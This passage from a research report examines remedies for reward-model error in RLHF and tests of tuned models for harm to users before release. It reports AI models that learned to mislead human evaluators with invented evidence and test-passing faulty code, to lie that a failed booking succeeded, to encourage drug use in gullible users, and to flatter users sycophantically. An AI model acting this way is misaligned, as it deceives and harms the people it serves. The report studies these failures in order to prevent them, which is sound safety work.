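Now compare this disputed answer with an agreed one, which all ten reward models score 1 and whose pessimistic reward is therefore 1 for any β. The disputed answer has the higher mean reward, but under the exact formula the agreed answer has the higher pessimistic reward whenever β is below about 2.2. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, training on the mean would raise the disputed answer's share to 60% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 0.25. Training on the pessimistic reward would cut it to 36% at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 0.25.

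*A Unifying Lens* recommends the variance formula for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when β is small. But the variance formula can give a result below the lowest member's score, as the table shows. A developer could limit the damage by using that lowest score as a floor. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show which formula works better in training.

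Another practical difficulty is that the formula depends on the zero point of each reward model's scores, which is arbitrary for each prompt and doesn't matter when a developer averages the scores. Take the earlier example, in which 30% of the reference model's answers agree with a user's false belief and five reward models put the reward gap for agreement at −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. With β = 1/3, training on the mean would give 44% agreement. The pessimistic reward gives different results for two sets of scores that express identical preferences. If every reward model scores correcting answers at 0, the models differ only on the agreeing answers, and pessimism lowers agreement to 33%. If every reward model scores agreeing answers at 0, they differ only on the correcting answers, and pessimism raises agreement to 56%.

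Eisenstein and colleagues likewise call the minimum and the median meaningless unless the reward models share a zero point. One reasonable choice is to subtract from each reward model's score its average score for the reference model's answers to the same prompt. In the example, this gives 39% agreement. Pessimism then discourages the model from changing its behavior in ways whose reward is uncertain.

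### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the chance that the tuned model is no better than the reference model. In their example, a model chooses among three answers, and the worst answer has the highest and least reliable score. The reference model picks each answer equally often. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of noisy scores around the true ones and tuned the model on each set. When they ignored the variance of the scores, the tuned model was worse than the reference model 39% of the time. When they used the variance, the figure fell to 0.15%. (That would be one and a half draws out of 1,000, so it presumably comes from a fitted curve.) The example favors using the variance, because the worst answer has the least reliable score.

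Their method, risk-aware policy optimisation, divides by the variance where the pessimistic reward subtracts it:

new score = (average score − c) / variance

The baseline c is an average of the scores for answers to the same prompt, with less weight given to uncertain scores. Suppose three answers score 3, 2 and 0, with variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.25. Then c is 1.06 and the new scores are 0.5, 3.8 and −4.2. Training still favours the uncertain top answer, but far less than the reliable second one. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from each original score, a setting that had worked best in earlier research, would give 2.6, 1.98 and −0.03, which changes the scores very little.

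Banerjee and colleagues prove that an update weighted in this way has the lowest possible risk of making the model worse, if the update is small and the reward errors follow a bell curve. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 possible answers, the weighted update made the model worse 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 16% to 19% for an update that ignored uncertainty. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the reward made little difference, and subtracting all of it raised the risk to between 20% and 33%.

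The proof does not carry over to language models intact, because it requires a limit on each update that PPO can't apply to whole answers. The researchers therefore used the new score with PPO's ordinary KL limit, which is no longer optimal. These are the shares of tuned models that were no better than the reference model, with the earlier results for ordinary rewards included for comparison:

| Tuned model and reward | KL limit 0.5 | KL limit 2 | KL limit 8 |
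|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, ordinary | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B, variance subtracted | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B, divided by variance | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, variance subtracted | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, divided by variance | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

Dividing by the variance clearly helped, especially under strong pressure. But the table shows only how often tuned models failed to improve. A cautious method could fail rarely yet improve the model less than an ordinary reward does when it works. The results for subtraction are also weaker evidence against it than they seem, because the experiment didn't test the stronger penalty that the general formula prescribes for a small β. In that formula, the coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to β = 5, which is very weak optimisation.

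### Uncertainty-aware GRPO

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their scores. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

Pan and colleagues show how one unreliable score can distort the advantages of a whole group of answers. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, while one padded with bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The four answers in the group average 9, so the padded answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15.

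Their remedy uses the range that their reward model predicts for each score. They convert its width into a noise variance and calculate

advantage = [signal / (signal + noise)] × (score − group average) / √signal

where noise is the noise variance of that answer, and signal is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. The padded answer's advantage falls from +1.66 to about +0.40.

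The good answer is still below the average, and its advantage falls from −0.15 to about −0.22. The method reduces the unreliable score's influence on its own answer but leaves that score in the group average. The baseline that Banerjee and colleagues use would fix this, because with the same noise variances it would be about 5.4 and the good answer would count as better than average. Pan and colleagues also divide the full width of the range by a number meant for half the width, which makes the noise variance four times too large if errors follow a bell curve.

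The main experiments test whether the reward model can identify which of its scores are reliable, using three datasets with known ratings. Among the half of the answers with the narrowest ranges, the predicted scores explained 54%, 79% and 98% of the variation in the ratings, slightly more than the best competing methods. The main experiments don't test whether the method improves training, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work, so the abstract's claim that the method reduces reward hacking is premature.

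### A reward model that predicts its own uncertainty

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, did use the idea in training. Their reward model predicts a bell curve for each answer's score. They measure uncertainty by how much that curve overlaps with the curves of other recently scored answers, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical curves. The reward used in training is the curve's mean minus 10 times the average overlap.

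They used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of reward. GPT-4o-mini then compared the tuned models' answers with GPT-4o's:

| Reward | Best win rate | Training step of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| Mean of five minus half the variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Minimum of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Predicted mean minus overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

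All three ensemble rules let training run longer before the answers got worse, but only the minimum reached a higher peak than the standard reward model, and only by about a point. The overlap penalty did better, with one reward model instead of five. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between random seeds, so the small differences may be noise. The overlap penalty's lead of more than four points is more convincing, though it comes from one language model and one AI judge.

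It is less clear why the overlap penalty works. Suppose all the predicted curves have a standard deviation of 1. An answer with a typical mean overlaps almost completely with the others and loses 10 points, while an answer that scores 4 points above them has an overlap of 0.14 and loses 1.4. The penalty therefore treats an extreme score as certain, the opposite of what a developer would want if that score is a mistake. The advantage shrinks as high-scoring answers become common in training, because each is then compared with others like it.

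The size of the penalty also mattered. With no penalty, training went about as well as with a standard reward model. When the penalty's multiplier was 50 instead of 10, the language model failed to learn a stable way of answering. Too large a penalty can therefore deprive users of most of the improvement that training was meant to provide.

### Errors that pessimism leaves alone

Ensembles help when their members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues used single reward models and ensembles of five to choose the best of several summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the language model. Summaries chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members came from different runs. Averaging the members' scores usually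 worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them, though taking the lowest score was generally worse.

Varied ensembles also made quality less likely to fall as the reward rose during reinforcement learning. But the larger reward model used to judge quality had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their mistakes. The researchers found more overoptimisation when they used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge instead.

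The formula does not correct errors that all the reward models share. If every reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, the pessimistic reward is also 2 points too high, whatever β is. The same is true of the mean, the minimum and the variance formula.

Pessimism can make matters worse. In the example with ten reward models, it moved the tuned model from an answer that most of them scored 2 to one that all of them scored 1. If the second answer was flattery that deserved −1, the developer has trained the language model to flatter, despite paying for five or ten reward models.

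Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training on it approaches the result of training on the true reward, provided that the models' errors average out to zero. They also prove that reward hacking persists if the models share errors.

Using judges from different model families does not always prevent training from collapsing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers rewarded solutions that four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, judged favourably. Training still collapsed late on, as it had when the model judged only its own work.

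Afrin and Shihab show that in best-of-N, the chosen answer is on average at most 2√(2v log N) worse than the best one available, where v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. With ten reward models, a typical error of 1 and N = 16, this limit is about 1.5 if the errors are independent and about 4.1 if their correlation is 0.75. The limit holds if extreme errors are no more common than a bell curve predicts.

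*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one, not just the few a developer has trained. That would cover some errors that no ensemble member reveals. The developer still has to decide how strong a correlation to assume. A reward can also correlate well with quality overall but badly overrate a few rare answers.

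### A penalty for a known bias

If the developer knows what the shared error is, the simplest remedy is to subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues work out how many points to subtract for agreeing with a user's false belief. They look for the tuned model that agrees no more often than the reference model and is otherwise as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. With β as the weight on the KL penalty, the answer is

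corrected reward = r − λ × A

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

The variable A is 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier formula for the change in a trait's share, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers that agree with the false belief, and m₀ is the average over its answers that correct it.

If every agreeing answer scores 0.4 above every correcting one, λ is 0.4. But λ can be very different from the reward gap when a few scores are extreme. In the earlier example where 1% of agreeing answers scored 5 and the rest scored 0, the gap was −0.95, so a developer who looked only at averages would see no need for a penalty. At β = 1 the formula also gives λ = 0, but at β = 0.5 it gives λ = 1.7, which brings agreement down from 97% to its original 50%.

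The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it affects how often the model agrees but not which agreeing answers it gives. In that example, almost all of the agreeing answers that remain are the overrated ones that scored 5. The penalty also only keeps the model from agreeing more often than the reference model does. If the reference model already agrees with half of its users' mistakes, the tuned model will too, unless the developer chooses a larger penalty.

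Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not generalise to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts containing false beliefs, which keeps average agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise on some prompts. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time on two equally common kinds of prompt, with a reward gap of 0.8 on one and 0 on the other. At β = 1, a penalty of 0.4 keeps the average at 50%, but agreement rises to 60% on the first kind and falls to 40% on the second.

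The hardest part is calculating A, because the developer needs a detector that can tell whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the model's activations. They warn that users often only imply their beliefs and that mild endorsement can look like neutrality. Fein and colleagues had weak results when they tried to distinguish agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones in reward models' activations, which suggests that a probe would struggle to judge whether the user is right.

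Training also increases whatever rewarded behavior the detector misses. Suppose half of the reference model's answers agree with the user, agreement adds 0.4 points to the reward, and the detector catches 90% of it. At β = 1, a penalty of 0.4 on detected agreement keeps overall agreement at 51%. At β = 0.1, the same penalty lets undetected agreement grow from 5% of all answers to 74%, and overall agreement reaches 86%, compared with 98% without any penalty. A detector that looks accurate on the reference model's answers may therefore give little protection when β is low.

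No one has tested this penalty end to end. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. That supports the general idea, but it doesn't show what happens when a language model can learn over thousands of updates to evade the detector, or whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the model's usefulness than a cruder one. The experiment in which a length penalty made a model overconfident and less accurate is a good reason to test both.

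### Choosing between the remedies

The choice depends mainly on whether the reward models disagree or are wrong in the same way. Suppose again that the estimated gap for agreement from five reward models is 0.2 ± 0.5. If the reference model's rate of agreement is 30% and β = 1/3, the forecasts for the tuned model's rate range from 15% to 78%.

If the disagreement comes from too little data, the best remedy is to gather more comparisons, which takes money and time but doesn't make the model less useful. This uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many. If the uncertainty were halved and the central estimate stayed at 0.2, the forecasts would run from 27% to 62%.

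The developer may not need to quadruple the whole dataset. In the earlier example of a Bayesian last layer, the training data had no comparisons between answers that differed in one feature, and adding three would halve the uncertainty about that feature. But Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, so a developer should test the selection method before relying on it. More comparisons from the same raters won't remove a preference that those raters share.

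Pessimism makes sense when the reward models disagree and the developer can't collect enough data to find out which are right. However, it also penalizes good answers that are unusual. In the first example, with β = 0.25, disagreement from two of the ten reward models almost eliminated an answer. If the other eight were right, users lose the better answer. A developer can check for this by having people compare the answers that the mean and the pessimistic reward rank differently. Current evidence suggests that dividing by the variance works better than subtracting a small multiple of it, and that a varied ensemble with a plain average is a reasonable starting point.

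A targeted penalty suits a bias that the developer can name, measure and detect. It moves the forecasts without narrowing them. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would centre them on 30%, but they would still range from 9% to 66%. A penalty of 0.7 would keep all five at or below 30%, with the lowest at 2%. The penalty's side effects depend on the detector's mistakes. If the detector often treats agreement with a correct user as sycophancy, the tuned model will learn to contradict people who are right.

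Optimising less, by raising β or stopping sooner, is the only one of these remedies that does not require knowing where the errors are. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from an inaccurate reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors divided by β. In the running example, raising β from 1/3 to 1 would narrow the forecasts to between 24% and 46%.

Raising β also weakens the effect of everything the reward model gets right. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the earlier rule, that the average score rises in proportion to 1/β, is exact when scores follow a bell curve. Raising β from 1/3 to 1 therefore gives up two-thirds of the gain, on coding questions and polite refusals as much as on flattery. Some of that loss may be avoidable. In their tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence, while PPO and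 GRPO fell well short. A developer could use best-of-N to get more reward without moving further from the reference model, but would have to generate N answers to every request.

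## Testing the tuned model for harm to users before release

A developer who trains with a cautious reward and penalises every known bias can still produce a model that harms its users. A rising reward doesn't rule this out, so the developer has to test how the tuned model behaves and, where possible, how it affects users.

Researchers have linked reward training to flattery that distorts users' judgement, to wrong answers that persuade people, and to bad treatment of the few users who are easiest to mislead. The evidence varies in strength, and critics have found serious faults in some of it.

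### Flattery and validation

Some of the standard tests come from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, and checked whether the comments were warmer when the prompt said "I wrote" or "I really like" the text. They also challenged correct answers, hinted at wrong ones, and credited famous poems to the wrong poet to see whether the model would go along with the mistake. Sycophancy appeared in all four tests. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged, and a hint at a wrong answer cut Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

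The same researchers found some evidence that the reward was partly responsible for sycophancy. For 266 common misconceptions, they used Claude 2's reward model to compare a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake with a truthful one. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Two kinds of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced two kinds in another model. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

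How much was present by then matters for testing. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. These are their results for agreement with the user's stated opinions and for giving up a correct answer under pressure:

| Model and test | After imitation stage | After preference tuning | Final model |
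|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, opinions | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, opinions | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B, pressure | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B, pressure | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B, pressure | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Across all three tests, including one on personal advice, preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase in the table, for OLMo 3 on opinions, came after a further stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. These are small models, and their developers tuned them directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the results are weaker evidence about strong optimisation against a reward model. They still show that comparing a tuned model with its reference model is not enough, because SmolLM3 would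 pass that comparison on opinions even though its final agreement rate is 92%.

Agreement rates also count replies that agree with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 3,298 messages, with each claim labeled as valid or not. An AI grader sorts each reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it only if the claim needed correcting and the reply failed to challenge it. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

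The evidence that human raters reward unwarranted agreement looks weaker when warranted agreement is counted separately. In three public preference datasets, raters chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of this preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But on invalid claims about moral and personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and −2.3 in a dataset designed to collect diverse values. The margin seems to depend heavily on who judges the answers and what instructions they are given.

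AI judges can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scoring rules that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained with rules that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble; when they chose values at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points across 14 models. Developers whose products store information about users should therefore run these tests with memory switched on.

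### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that users often don't discount what an overly agreeable model tells them, though doing so might limit the harm. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chat model for eight rounds. The model either endorsed or disapproved of the participant's actions. The endorsing version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

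People who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments that used written scenarios with another 1,605 people. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic answers, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic ones.

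Participants still rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and were more willing to use the same source again. Whether the tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how people judged their own conduct, so removing only the gushing language probably does not remove the harm.

These experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so they can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. Part of the difference between the groups may be because the disapproving chatbot helped people.

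Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without a chatbot. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to an assistant, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

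The ordinary assistant was sycophantic too, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. Yet the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who chatted with it than among those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would be larger. The more sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap less, and its effect was not significantly different from having no chat. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary assistant.

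The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, where people want to be told they were right, and compared approving responses with disapproving ones. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly studied impersonal choices, where even a flattering assistant can supply useful facts, and compared ordinary flattery with more of it. In both, the more sycophantic version did worse on the researchers' main measure. The finding that some sycophantic advice beats no advice therefore offers little reassurance to a developer who is choosing between two versions of a model.

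Some smaller tests measure beliefs directly. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices' wrong beliefs became neutral or correct more often with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a highly sycophantic one.

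Before release, a developer could run a trial of this kind by randomly assigning volunteers to the candidate model, the current model or the reference model. The main outcome should be a measure such as whether users' beliefs became more accurate or whether they considered the other person's side, rather than satisfaction. Ratings of the conversations can supplement this measure. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People's ratings of chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy differed greatly on the first two but only moderately on excitement, so excitement alone is a poor warning sign of sycophancy.

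### Wrong answers that persuade

Training on people's approval can also make errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers that language models gave before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one.

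For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
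|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the tuned models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while accuracy barely changed. The tuned models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests. The program it replaced had passed 58%, and its error was easy to find.

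The story results now look much less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the code and found that the language model was given only a small part of each story during training, and the reward model was given none of it. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the part the language model received. Because the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could teach the language model little except how to sound convincing.

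They repeated the training with the general reward model, but with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved as the reward increased, but it didn't fall either. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not be the only reason for the original result.

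The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and a strict length limit may have encouraged dense code. Even so, the programming result seems more relevant to ordinary practice, because developers reward code for passing incomplete tests. The story result is best read as a warning about questions on which neither the model nor the reward can check the facts, and it doesn't measure how often standard training makes wrong answers more persuasive.

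A developer can collect questions with known answers, keep those that both the reference model and the tuned model get wrong, and give people limited time to judge the models' answers. If people accept the tuned model's wrong answers more often than the reference model's, training has made the errors more persuasive. Detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 45% to 55% with 80% probability takes about 400 independent judgements of each model, at the usual 5% significance level.

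A model misleads users when it gives a wrong answer and they accept it, so the calculation has to include accuracy. Suppose the reference model is right 60% of the time and people accept 40% of its wrong answers. It then misleads them on 16% of questions. If the tuned model is right 70% of the time but people accept 60% of its wrong answers, it misleads them on 18% of questions, which is more than the reference model despite its higher accuracy.

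A detector that reads the model's activations may not be a reliable substitute for human judges. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own tuned model.

### Singling out the users who can be misled

Hired raters usually judge conversations written by strangers, so a model can learn only what pleases raters in general. Training on users' own clicks can teach it what pleases each kind of user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users. In each round, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters talked to the simulated users, who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it towards the conversations that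 users liked and away from those they disliked before starting the next round.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted encouragement and would reward the model for giving it.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users respond well to honest advice. Only 2% were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to harmful answers. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others appropriately. It still did so when the descriptions did not state that the users were gullible.

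Standard tests mostly missed this. Even when every simulated user was gameable, training often had no effect on scores from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests or from a test of toxic language. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. Using an AI filter to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and started talking users out of booking.

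The experiments involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic. Their argument depends only on a small minority of users rewarding harmful answers and the model being able to recognise them. That seems plausible, but nobody has shown how strongly a commercial model would learn from these users' feedback when it is mixed with millions of ordinary clicks.

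An average over all users can hide harm to a small group. If a model behaves harmfully in 90% of conversations with a vulnerable 2% of its users and never with the rest, its overall rate is only 1.8%. A developer who recruits test users at random needs about 15,000 conversations to get 300 with the vulnerable group. Testing that group separately takes far fewer conversations. If 300 independent conversations with vulnerable users contain no harmful answer, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate in such conversations is below 1%.

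Testing should start with simulated users, so that no vulnerable person is exposed to a model that may encourage drug use. The developer can write pairs of prompts that make the same request but describe different users, one independent and the other lonely and easily led. If the model gives harmful answers much more often to one kind of user than the other, that is a reason to stop the release. The prompts should resemble the conversations used in training, because the model learned from those which cues to respond to. People also need to read some of the answers, since the AI judges in this study often missed subtle steering.

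Tests need to cover other users as well as vulnerable ones. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were ordinary adults, and sycophantic answers affected people with a range of personality traits and attitudes to AI.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a release process can fail even when its results are encouraging. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

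OpenAI then tested the combined model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. The release process included no test for sycophancy, though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

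Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt as a quick fix. Restoring the previous version took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

The weak point was the interpretation of the A/B test. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had introduced thumbs data as a reward. A model trained to earn clicks should do well on a test that counts them. Users may also like a flattering model as much as a better one, as participants did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so it was hard to tell from their approval whether the update was better or just more flattering. The testers' unease was vaguer but more informative, because it was less likely if the update was simply an improvement. If OpenAI had acted on it, it would have kept the previous version,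 which it restored a few days later.

It is well established that OpenAI released the update, found it too sycophantic and withdrew it. The details of the checks come only from OpenAI, but they are embarrassing enough to be credible. The cause is less certain. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that the changes "may have played a part", and it published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal. That signal and the weakening of the primary reward are both plausible causes, but the update also involved memory and new data. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' later results on user profiles make memory a more plausible cause.

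A sycophancy test might have caught the problem before release, because the update's flattery was obvious and Sharma and colleagues had published such tests 18 months earlier. But those tests barely detected a problem in the models that Williams and colleagues had trained on user feedback. If the update had also scored well, OpenAI might have had another reason to overrule its testers.

OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also proposed an "alpha" phase in which interested users would try a model early. Few of the users most at risk will probably volunteer, so the phase would not replace separate tests for them.

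### A release procedure

Before anyone sees how the candidate model performs, the developer should write down the tests, the sample sizes and the results that will block release. Otherwise, the people deciding will have to judge whether an awkward result is serious enough to hold back a finished product.

Each harm needs two limits. The first is on how much its rate increases from the reference model, since that change shows the effect of reward training. The second is on the absolute rate, because the reference model's rate may already be too high. Comparing the candidate with the version now in use shows how the update would change what users experience.

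The wording of the limit matters as much as the number. Suppose inappropriate agreement rises from 30% in the reference model to 34% in the tuned model, with 500 prompts tested on each. If the samples are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −2 to +10 percentage points. The model would pass a rule that blocks release only after a statistically significant rise, but fail one that requires the developer to rule out a rise of more than 5 points. The second rule is safer because a developer can't pass it by testing too few prompts.

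Stricter rules produce more false alarms. If a harmless model takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The plan should let the developer repeat a failed test on fresh prompts and state how many times, because a limit on harm has no effect if the developer can keep retesting until the model passes.

Developers should first test the tuned model for biases already measured in the reward model. For example, if the reward model favours the option listed first, they should swap the order of options in users' questions and see whether the tuned model's recommendation changes. They should also test for any trait that training penalised and for traits that might have replaced it, since overconfidence replaced length when researchers penalised long answers.

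Tests for sycophancy should also include users who are right, because a model can score perfectly on resisting false claims by contradicting everyone. In Yang and colleagues' test, a simulated user objects to an answer with increasing force, first with a bare objection, then an appeal to authority, then a reasoned argument and finally a citation. Running the same sequence when the model's first answer is wrong shows whether it can accept a valid correction.

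None of these results should come from the signal that trained the model. That excludes the reward model's own score, as well as thumbs-up rates if clicks were part of the reward. An AI judge that helped train the model is also a poor choice. Better options are checks against facts, complete sets of program tests, and the judgement of experts with plenty of time. User satisfaction is still worth measuring, but a good result there should not offset a failure on another measure.

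Most of these tests involve only a few messages, but some of the worst reported cases developed over long conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs rationally while talking to a chatbot that favours agreement. In the simulations, some users became firmly convinced of something false. This happened much less often to users who suspected the chatbot was sycophantic, but they were still at risk, so warning users does not replace fixing the model. A developer can test for drift by having a simulated user return to the same false belief over twenty or more rounds, with memory on, and comparing the model's last answer with its first.

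Finally, the plan has to specify what happens when the model scores well but experienced testers object. If several of them independently report the same kind of problem, one workable rule is to delay release until someone has built a test for it and the model has passed.

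## Tracing a fault back to the reward that caused it

A release test may show that a tuned model has a bad habit without showing which reward caused it. If the developer hides the habit but keeps the reward, the next model will probably learn it again. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of finding such a reward. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors, a mostly harmless habit that OpenAI traced to a reward for a playful personality.

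### Measuring the habit and finding where it clusters

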